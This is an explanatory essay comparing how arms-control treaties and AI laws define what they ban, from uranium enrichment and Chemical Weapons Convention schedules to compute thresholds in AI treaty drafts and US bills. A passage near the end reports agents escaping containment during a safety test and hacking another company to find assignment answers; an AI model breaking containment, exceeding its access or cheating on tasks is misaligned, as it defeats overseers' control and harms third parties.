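A classified review could reduce the disagreement about how hard it would be to make a weapon from HALEU, which Cosgrove and Read concede outsiders can hardly quantify. It could not settle how much risk small reactors are worth. Suppose the weapons laboratories reported that a capable state could make a weapon with great difficulty and a terrorist group almost certainly could not. Kemp and colleagues could still want a limit of 12%, because they worry about states as well as terrorists. Cosgrove and Read could still prefer 20%, because they put more value on small reactors and industrial heat.

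The answer can also change while uranium stays the same. In the 1960s it was sensible to ignore a fuel that existed only in small batches, but it may not be once power stations hold tonnes of it. Skill changes too, as Kemp and colleagues point out in discussing the spread of design tools. A line based on a physical property can therefore go out of date, although this one has lasted, with interruptions, for about seventy years.

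The measurement of enrichment has not gone out of date. Participants in the HALEU dispute disagree about whether fuel enriched to 19.75% is dangerous, but none disputes the figure. If governments lowered the limit to 12%, inspectors could apply the new rule with the instruments they already have.

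## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention define a chemical weapon?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone holds as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody had made when diplomats wrote the treaty. A narrower annex lists chemicals by their molecular structure, which a chemist can identify about as reliably as a nuclear inspector can measure enrichment. Governments have to declare certain work with the listed chemicals and open sites to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

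### The three schedules

The list has three parts, called schedules. To place a chemical in one of them, governments weigh the danger it poses against its usefulness to industry. The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* come down to this:

| Schedule | Risk to the Convention's aims | Peaceful use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Little or none | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin |
| 2 | Significant | Not made in large commercial quantities | BZ, an incapacitating agent |
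| 3 | Some | May be made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, an ingredient in making plastics |

All three schedules also include precursors, which are chemicals that can be used to make toxic ones. A chemical's history as a weapon is a reason to list it in Schedule 1 or Schedule 3.

Under the guidelines, Schedule 1 is for chemicals whose toxicity and other properties "would" enable someone to use them as weapons. The word is "could" for Schedule 2 and "might" for Schedule 3. The guidelines give no lethal dose or other number to separate the three, so governments have to judge each case. That judgment also depends on commercial use, which can change. If industry found a large market for a Schedule 2 chemical, the case for moving it to Schedule 3 would become stronger, although its toxicity would be the same. A chemical's schedule is therefore partly a choice, like the 20% line for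 uranium, even though toxicity is a physical property.

A chemical's schedule determines how closely governments and inspectors watch it. Costanzi Research describes the requirements for Schedule 1 as particularly stringent. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, notes that inspections also extend to plants making "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", a very broad class of carbon compounds outside the schedules.

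### How an entry can cover a whole family

Some entries name single molecules. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, has an entry to itself, and the entry for sulfur mustards names nine chemicals one by one. Other entries describe a structure and cover every molecule that has it. The first entry in Schedule 1, as it appears in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), covers the nerve agents sarin and soman and all their close relatives:

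*O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates*

An alkyl group is a cluster of carbon and hydrogen atoms attached to the rest of a molecule. Me is methyl, with one carbon atom, and Et is ethyl, with two. n-Pr and i-Pr are both propyl, with three carbons arranged differently. "≤C10" means up to ten carbons, and "cycloalkyl" means they can form a ring. A phosphonofluoridate has a phosphorus atom bonded to a fluorine atom, a carbon atom and two oxygen atoms, one of them by a double bond.

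A chemist with a drawing of a molecule can compare it with the entry in three steps:

1. Does the molecule have this core?
2. Does the carbon next to the phosphorus belong to a methyl, ethyl or propyl group?
3. Does the single-bonded oxygen carry an alkyl group of ten carbons or fewer?

Sarin's chemical name is O-isopropyl methylphosphonofluoridate. It meets every condition because it has the required core, a methyl group on the phosphorus and a three-carbon group on the oxygen. Soman differs only in having a six-carbon group on the oxygen, and it also meets every condition. Sodium monofluorophosphate, an ingredient in many toothpastes, also has phosphorus bonded to fluorine, but it does not meet the first condition because it contains no carbon.

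A computer program can do the same. It stores the molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and searches for the core. Then it follows the bonds outward from the phosphorus and counts the carbons in each branch. Two programs that apply the rule correctly will give the same result, without any information about what the molecule does to people.

A quicker method is to look up the chemical's CAS number, an identifier from a registry run by the Chemical Abstracts Service, but this only works for registered molecules. When three governments proposed adding two new families to Schedule 1 in 2018, the example molecules in their text had no known CAS number, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

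A lookup table could not hold every member of a large family. Leaving out rings and mirror-image forms, there are 879 alkyl groups with up to ten carbons. With four permitted groups on the phosphorus, the sarin entry covers at least 4 × 879, or 3,516, molecules. By comparison, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook of declared chemicals has 2,236 entries for all three schedules together, according to the National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* page. Most molecules in the sarin family have probably never been made, but the Convention still covers them.

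### The ban does not depend on the list

The schedules identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. Under the Annex itself, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". News reports often describe them, as shorthand, as a list of banned substances. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) and the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* both do so in their headlines.

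The definition is in Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes in full. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Its origin and method of production make no difference. The general purpose criterion then exempts what people hold for permitted purposes, in fitting types and quantities. The permitted purposes are:

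- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The same test applies to precursors. Shells and other devices designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons, even if they are empty and the chemical is stored elsewhere.

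A chemical can therefore be a weapon without being on the list. Chlorine is in none of the schedules, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. But armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and chlorine in a shell would be a chemical weapon today. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* counts items with peaceful civilian uses as chemical weapons when somebody intends to use them as weapons. A listed chemical can also be legal to hold. HN2, a nitrogen mustard in Schedule 1, has long been a cancer drug.

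Taken alone, the definition of a toxic chemical would cover far too much. It sets no minimum toxicity, and many ordinary products can kill someone who swallows enough of them. The drafters could define toxic chemicals this broadly, by their effects, because a second condition, based on purpose, narrows what counts as a weapon. A company that makes bleach for cleaning has a permitted purpose, so it breaks no rule.

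That second condition is the difficult one for inspectors because they cannot measure intent, but they can check whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks needs only a small amount of nerve agent, so inspectors could reject that explanation if they found ten tonnes there. Article II also uses quantity in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The definition covers plants built or used since 1946 to make Schedule 1 chemicals or any other potential weapon chemical that has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that country. There are exceptions, for example for very small plants.

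### Salisbury and the missing nerve agents

On March 4, 2018, an attacker tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on June 30 led to a death. OPCW experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which belonged to a group called Novichoks and was not in any of the convention's schedules.

Novichoks had been missing from the list even though the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, years before the Convention took effect, as the Arms Control Association points out. Article I already prohibited using one to poison people, because a Novichok held for that purpose is a chemical weapon under the definition in Article II. The gap in the list did affect monitoring, because governments did not have to declare Novichoks as Schedule 1 chemicals and inspectors did not check for them on that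 basis.

The Convention has two procedures for changes, both in its *Article XV Amendments*. A full amendment needs a special conference, a majority of all member states with nobody voting against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favor. One determined government can stop it. For changes to the Annex on Chemicals there is a faster procedure, which requires only that the change be administrative or technical. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used it to propose two families of Novichoks:

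| Date | What happened | Time limit in Article XV |
|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2018 | The three governments submit their proposal | |
| December 14, 2018 | The OPCW's Director-General issues an evaluation | 60 days from receipt |
| January 14, 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 days from receipt |
| By mid-April 2019 | A member state objects | 90 days from the recommendation |
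| November 27, 2019 | The annual conference of all member states adopts the proposal | The next session |
| December 10, 2019 | The Director-General notifies governments | |
| June 7, 2020 | The change takes effect | 180 days from notification |

The change took legal effect 600 days after it was proposed and 826 days after the poisoning. If nobody had objected, the proposal would have counted as approved in April 2019 and could have taken effect that October. The objection delayed the change by about eight months but could not block it, whereas a single vote against a full amendment would have done so.

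Russia submitted its own proposals in November 2018, including a narrower version of one of the Novichok families and a different class of nerve agents, carbamates. According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Russia consulted the other three governments in mid-2019 and submitted a modified text in September that took account of the Director-General's evaluation. Russia left out a further group of chemicals that OPCW staff had judged not to meet the Schedule 1 criteria, so the guidelines had some effect despite their loose wording. The conference adopted both sets of changes by consensus on the same day.

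Chemistry World reported that these were the first additions to the list since 1997. The schedules lacked Novichoks for roughly 23 years, and the procedure for adding them took less than two of those years. For most of that time no government had put a proposal through, perhaps because publishing the structures would have drawn attention to them. Shorter deadlines would not have helped with this lack of proposals, which is a problem for any treaty whose list changes only when a member asks.

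### When does a permitted purpose stop being permitted?

In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theater by spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The hostages were freed, but 125 people died from the chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Doctors safely use some chemicals of this type, such as the opioid fentanyl, under controlled conditions. Because Article II permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement, governments disagreed for years about whether police could use them as aerosols.

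On December 1, 2021, the OPCW's member states decided that aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose (*Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The reasoning is that an aerosol spreads unevenly through a crowd, people react differently to the same dose, and police would want the chemical to act fast, so the margin between a dose that sedates and one that kills can be very small. These chemicals are also legally distinct from tear gas and other riot control agents, which Article II limits to chemicals that are not listed in the Convention's schedules and whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

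The decision contains no list of chemicals. It had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021), and the conference passed it by 85 votes to 10, with Russia and China against. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to the news agency TASS that it did not specify which chemicals it banned. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere.

Shulgin has a point about certainty, since a police force with a new sedative would have to work out for itself whether the decision applied. But the figure of 10,000 is also a good argument against a list, which would be very hard to maintain and would include medicines found in every hospital. The decision instead restricts one way of using these chemicals and does not address medical or other permitted uses.

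In another TASS report, Shulgin argued that OPCW bodies can only decide by consensus and that the vote had no legal or practical meaning. His legal argument is weak, because Article VIII of the Convention allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. His claim that the vote had no practical meaning is harder to dismiss, because the only government to have used such an aerosol on a large scale is among those that reject the decision.

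The member states also based their understanding on the current state of science and asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to keep reviewing the subject. The text of Article II has not changed since the 1990s, but governments still have to interpret it in new cases.

### Molecules designed with AI

AI could widen the gap between the chemicals the Convention lists and those it bans as weapons. A working group of 15 experts studied the question for the Scientific Advisory Board during 2025 and reported in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that thousands of molecules chemically close to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The group also cited an experiment by Urbina and colleagues (2022), who adapted a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of structures that the model predicted to be very toxic, some of them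 related to known agents. These were only computer predictions, and producing a weapon would take much more than a predicted structure.

If somebody made one of these molecules as a weapon, Article II would cover it immediately. None of the group's 16 recommendations would change that definition. They mostly concern noticing new chemicals and recognizing misuse, both of which are difficult. Laboratories usually identify a substance by measuring its spectrum, a pattern that depends on its structure, and looking for a match in a reference library. These libraries contain only a fraction of existing molecules, so an unfamiliar one may have no match. The group also warned that tracking purchases of chemicals and equipment may reveal only some of the relevant activity once people can design molecules with AI and have a remote automated laboratory do the work.

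AI may help with the identification problem. Models can now predict spectra from molecular structures, which would let the OPCW add reference entries for chemicals that nobody has made. The group recommended that the OPCW explore such tools, along with models that predict how toxic and stable a chemical is and how easily instruments could detect it.

Governments could use such predictions to list chemicals before anyone uses them in an attack. The guidelines for Schedule 1 already allow this for a chemical that closely resembles a listed one and "can be expected to have" comparable properties. Large families like those added in 2019 work in much the same way. But a wider family is more likely to include a chemical that is useful to industry, and a prediction alone is weak evidence for putting a company under the treaty's strictest controls.

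### Why a definition by effect works for chemicals

The definition of a toxic chemical has stayed usable for three decades mainly because toxicity is a stable property. Sarin attacks the nervous system today just as it did in the 1940s, and equally pure batches have the same effect wherever they are made. A substance's properties stay the same even though better knowledge may change what people believe about them, as it did with the critical mass of uranium-235.

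Toxicologists can also measure toxicity, commonly by the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. For gases and aerosols they use the LC50, the equivalent concentration in air. These measurements are much less precise than measurements of enrichment. The OPCW's working group cites a 2018 paper by Luechtefeld and colleagues in which repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time on average. The paper's computer models, covering nine kinds of test and 190,000 chemicals, scored 87% on a measure of accuracy. Errors of this size would be a serious problem if the Convention set a legal limit at a particular dose, but it doesn't, and nobody disputes that the nerve agents in Schedule 1 are lethal in tiny amounts.

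A chemical's toxicity depends on the conditions of exposure. Fentanyl is much more dangerous when a crowd inhales it than when an anesthetist injects it, because the anesthetist controls the dose. A toxicity figure, like a critical mass, therefore has to be given with its conditions, which are the species, the dose and the route into the body. Another laboratory can then repeat the test on the same molecule years later, whereas an AI model with the same weights may score higher simply because testers have found better ways to prompt it.

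## How do AI treaty drafts and laws define what they ban?

The draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining what it controls by its effect, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman abilities that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody could safely test for.

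The four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants the world to stop developing superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. Their treaty would begin with the United States and China and might last for decades.

### A presumption instead of a test

Inspectors could not do much with that definition alone. If one government discovered a secret training run in another country, the two could argue for months over whether the finished model could destroy humanity, and conclusive proof would come too late. Under Article II of the draft, the parties must therefore presume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's training limits without explicit authorization is trying to create superintelligence. The accusing government only has to show how much computation the run used and that nobody had approved it.

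Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what trained models can do, but they limit computation instead because they think nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. They also consider testing after training inadequate, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. That would take much more invasive inspections.

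The draft therefore combines three kinds of definition. The parties want to prevent a capability, but they do so by presuming that the developer has a banned purpose, and they use the size of the training run as a proxy for that purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the holder of a chemical show a permitted purpose. Article II of the MIRI draft has no such defense, so a developer with a harmless purpose has to get permission first. The treaty's technical body could grant it even for runs above the limit, for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. But if a national weather service trained an oversized forecasting model without asking, the other parties would have to presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

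That could be a serious mistake, because the penalties can escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project by other means. Scher and colleagues are much more worried about the opposite mistake. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that limits should be cautious because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below 10% has much less reason to accept a presumption this strict.

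The draft's definition of AI itself is very broad. Scher and colleagues adapted it from a whistleblower protection bill by the American senator Chuck Grassley, and they admit it might cover spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a treaty that banned only machine learning would encourage developers to look for other routes to superintelligence. The broad definition does little harm as long as the limits on training narrow what the treaty bans, as the purpose test does in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

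### The numbers in the MIRI draft

The draft has four main limits. The last uses the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, as a unit of computing speed.

| What the limit applies to | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| A post-training run | More than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | More than 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

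Scher and colleagues set their draft's limit at 10^24 FLOP, below what some developers had already used to train a model. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They cite as precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits that made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They do not expect a model trained on less than 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improved.

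The 10^24 FLOP limit is not a measured boundary. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It has the same three FLOP limits and cautions that many of the draft's numbers "should still be treated only as guesses".

Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps on the grounds that they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. One of their examples is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a bomb's yield is a fairly direct measure of its destructive power. Training compute is a less direct measure of what a model can do, because two training runs of 10^24 FLOP can produce models of very different ability.

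The lower limit for post-training is meant to restrict further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from greatly improving them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. Otherwise a developer could resume the original training of an old model and use another 10^24 FLOP.

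Before starting a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Under the earlier version, a run would have counted as approved if an international agency did not respond within 30 days. The training code may only use methods from an approved list, which can include particular model architectures. This list is the closest the draft comes to defining an AI model by its composition, although it controls how developers build a model and doesn't indicate how dangerous the result is.

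The technical body may also ask for copies of a partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying. Tested abilities therefore matter in this middle range, where training has already been approved. Above 10^24 FLOP, good test results would not make an unauthorized run legal.

### How to count the operations

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

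training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token in training, the computer performs about six operations per weight used, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations by 37 billion weights and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure in the MIRI draft.

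But operations can use numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Under the MIRI draft, the official count is either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft does not give a conversion rate for training runs, but it rates chips by multiplying speed by bit length, which suggests that one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones.

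On that assumption, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers counts as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and is banned. The same number of operations on 8-bit numbers counts as 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the run needs approval but is not banned. If the treaty counted only 16-bit equivalents, the 8-bit run would count as 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The higher-of-two rule prevents this lower count, which matters because developers have good commercial reasons to use shorter numbers anyway.

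The rule leaves open where a training run ends. The post-training limit applies to a single run, so on a literal reading a developer could improve an old model with three runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of 2.7 × 10^23. Each run would need approval, and inspectors could refuse the later ones, but a cumulative limit would be clearer than relying on inspectors to notice that the runs add up.

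A definition also has to settle how to treat computation that helps training without changing any weights. For example, developers often use one model to write examples for training another. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which does not obviously include writing examples. The European Union's AI Act handles this better, because its Recital 111 counts computation used for methods intended to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation.

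The draft also doesn't count computation that a model uses after training, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model often does better when it spends more computation on a problem. Scher and colleagues recognize that the omission could weaken the treaty if progress comes to depend less on large training runs.

### Chips that inspectors can count

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The MIRI draft therefore also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident.

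Scher and colleagues add up the computing speed of all the chips in a cluster that could train or run AI. They don't list which chips count as AI chips because there is no sharp line between those and other advanced chips. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is beyond an ordinary internet connection. The 2025 paper also adds a limit on memory that the earlier version lacked. Without it, people could more easily spread a large training run over many small clusters.

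According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They conclude that reaching the banned level on undeclared chips would be somewhat impractical. By the same arithmetic, however, someone with half a million dollars of legal, unmonitored hardware could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days and then break that part of the ban.

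Inspectors would also struggle to find clusters slightly over the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as data centers shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 100 H100-equivalents, about six times the MIRI limit, fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

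Sales records would help but are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be enough for tens of thousands of clusters just above the limit. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

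### A thousandfold spread

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The other four name a number: the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report these limits:

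| Proposal | Training banned above | License or monitoring above | Computing speed banned above | License or monitoring for speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
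| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The highest compute threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. By comparison, the long dispute over the IAEA's significant quantities was over a factor of about eight. A new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under the MIRI draft, but under either of the proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, it would not need a license for the size of its training run.

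The limits differ partly because the proposals have different aims. The MIRI team wants to stop progress below the level of the best models in 2025, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would let licensed developers train well beyond that. But even people with the same aim could choose different numbers, because no experiment has shown that models become dangerous at a particular amount of compute. Every training limit in the table is a round power of ten, and the three proposals with both a ban and a lower limit all set them exactly a factor of 100 apart. These numbers look like conventions, as the 20% line for uranium was, but physics sets a minimum of about 6% for a uranium bomb and no similar minimum is known for compute.

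A lower limit on training is more cautious but harder to enforce. Under the MIRI draft, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring could reach the banned amount of training in about two years. To reach 10^27 FLOP, a machine just below Aguirre's licensing limit for speed would need about 32 years at full speed, and one just below the limit of Miotti and colleagues would need more than 300. Inspectors would have fewer sites to find under these two proposals, but much larger models would be allowed.

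### Laws and bills

The laws in force in Europe and California use compute thresholds to determine which developers have extra duties, but neither bans a model for exceeding its threshold. Several American bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. A fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is the closest to the MIRI draft. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

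| Law or bill | What the decision depends on | Kind of definition | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Capability, with a proxy | Extra safety duties |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Proxy | Safety plans and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 operations, plus the developer's finances | Proxy | Safety plans and outside audits |
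| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level abilities, or the ability to disempower humanity | Capability | Ban |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluation before release | Capability | Approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluation before internal or external use | Capability | Government can block release |

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The threshold makes most cases easy to settle, but the Act's presumption, unlike the one in the MIRI draft, still lets the parties argue about what a model can do. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, and officials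 can designate a model below the threshold.

California's SB 53 uses a simpler rule based on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by excluding general-purpose models below that threshold. The law therefore doesn't cover a small model with alarming abilities, even if the evidence of those abilities is clear. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, as does a federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Washington think tank FPF, the federal proposal largely follows the states' definitions.

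European regulators would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but California's law would not cover it. The MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban the training run, while the other two treaty proposals would require a license.

Heim and Koessler advised that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Each proposal with two limits on training follows that advice, since the runs it bans are larger than the ones it licenses. Across all the proposals and laws, the order is partly reversed, with the lowest ban at 10^24 operations and some of the lightest duties starting at 10^26. California's legislators were deciding who should file reports and could accept missing some models, whereas the MIRI team thinks missing even one is too dangerous.

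#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines how to count operations more carefully than the MIRI draft. It covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid coverage by using whole-number arithmetic. The count also includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification.

On a literal reading of the bill, a small company that slightly adjusts a published model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 operations has made its own frontier model. The bill mostly avoids this problem by reserving its main duties for large developers. To count as large, a company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The heaviest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These figures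 measure the company rather than the model, but accountants can check them. The regulator could raise the thresholds for compute and money but not lower them.

The bill separately defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must assess whether each of their frontier models has capabilities that could create such a risk. The bill therefore uses compute to select models and a judgment about their capabilities to guide what happens next, roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended. According to Hashim and colleagues, a revised version by Representative Lori Trahan has no binding federal safety standards.

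#### The ban on superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

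Both definitions are much wider than MIRI's. Matching human performance is a lower bar than what most people mean by superintelligence, and the best models of late 2026 arguably meet it already, depending on which tasks count and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Reason, an American magazine that opposes the bill, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI. It also reported that the ban extends to systems with certain "precursor" traits. The word "undermining" causes a similar problem in the other definition, since a model could undermine a government without being anywhere near able to destroy humanity.

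The phrase about easy modification is still useful, because without it a developer could train a model with banned abilities, suppress them with a little post-training and claim that the finished model is legal. Anyone with the weights might easily reverse the suppression. But the summary does not specify how much effort counts as easy. One could measure effort by compute, as the MIRI draft does with its post-training limit, though some modifications need very little compute and considerable skill.

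A bigger difficulty is that a developer has to know before training whether the resulting model will be illegal. Scher and colleagues think nobody can predict this, so they resorted to limits on compute. Under the bill, people who try to violate or evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The word "attempts" in the summary suggests that prosecutors would consider what developers intended, but a company that builds ever stronger models without aiming at superintelligence would still not know where to stop. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI development would postpone this problem until a new federal agency had written clearer rules, which might well include a compute threshold.

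#### Testing before release or before any use

The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts avoid much of the prediction problem by having somebody evaluate the finished model. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing a model, while under SAFE, government evaluators inside the company would test it before the company used it internally.

The earlier date could matter. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. A rule that applied only at release would not prevent an unreleased model from doing the same. SAFE would cover internal use, but this incident happened during a safety test.

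The SAFE bill would also let a federal testing body limit a company's rate of progress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the body could choose to limit either the growth in capabilities or the inputs for developing frontier models. Limiting capabilities would require an agreed way to score them, while inputs could be measured by compute.

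## Can tests of capability serve as the legal definition?

The drafters of AI treaties are worried about capability, so a capability test is the most direct definition they could choose. It would cover a small model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, which California's compute threshold would miss, and it would exclude a huge but harmless weather model. New training methods would not make it obsolete, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition by effect still covers new chemicals.

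European law already relies partly on tests. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, officials can use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities. These include benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But the article doesn't specify the benchmark or the score that a court would need.

### What a tribunal would need

Suppose a treaty banned any "model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon", and one government accused a company abroad of having trained one. A tribunal would have to know who counts as a novice, which tasks to set and what score amounts to substantial help. It would also need a method for drawing out the model's best performance and a rule for cases where testers disagree. Finally, it would need a baseline, because a novice with a search engine can already find a good deal of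 information. Researchers call the help a model adds beyond that "uplift".

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, answered most of these questions for a study at Amazon. They recruited 527 participants and gave them fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some wrote an attack plan with an unreleased AI model, and some had only a search engine. Others wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

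| What the tribunal needs | What Gupta and colleagues chose for biology |
|---|---|
| A novice | Someone with at least one college course in the life sciences but no completed degree in them |
| A task | A written plan for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties |
| A comparison | The same task with a search engine and no AI model |
| A cut-off | A statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans |
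| A rule for disagreement | An extra expert, if two graders differ by 3 points or more on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points or more on a percentage |

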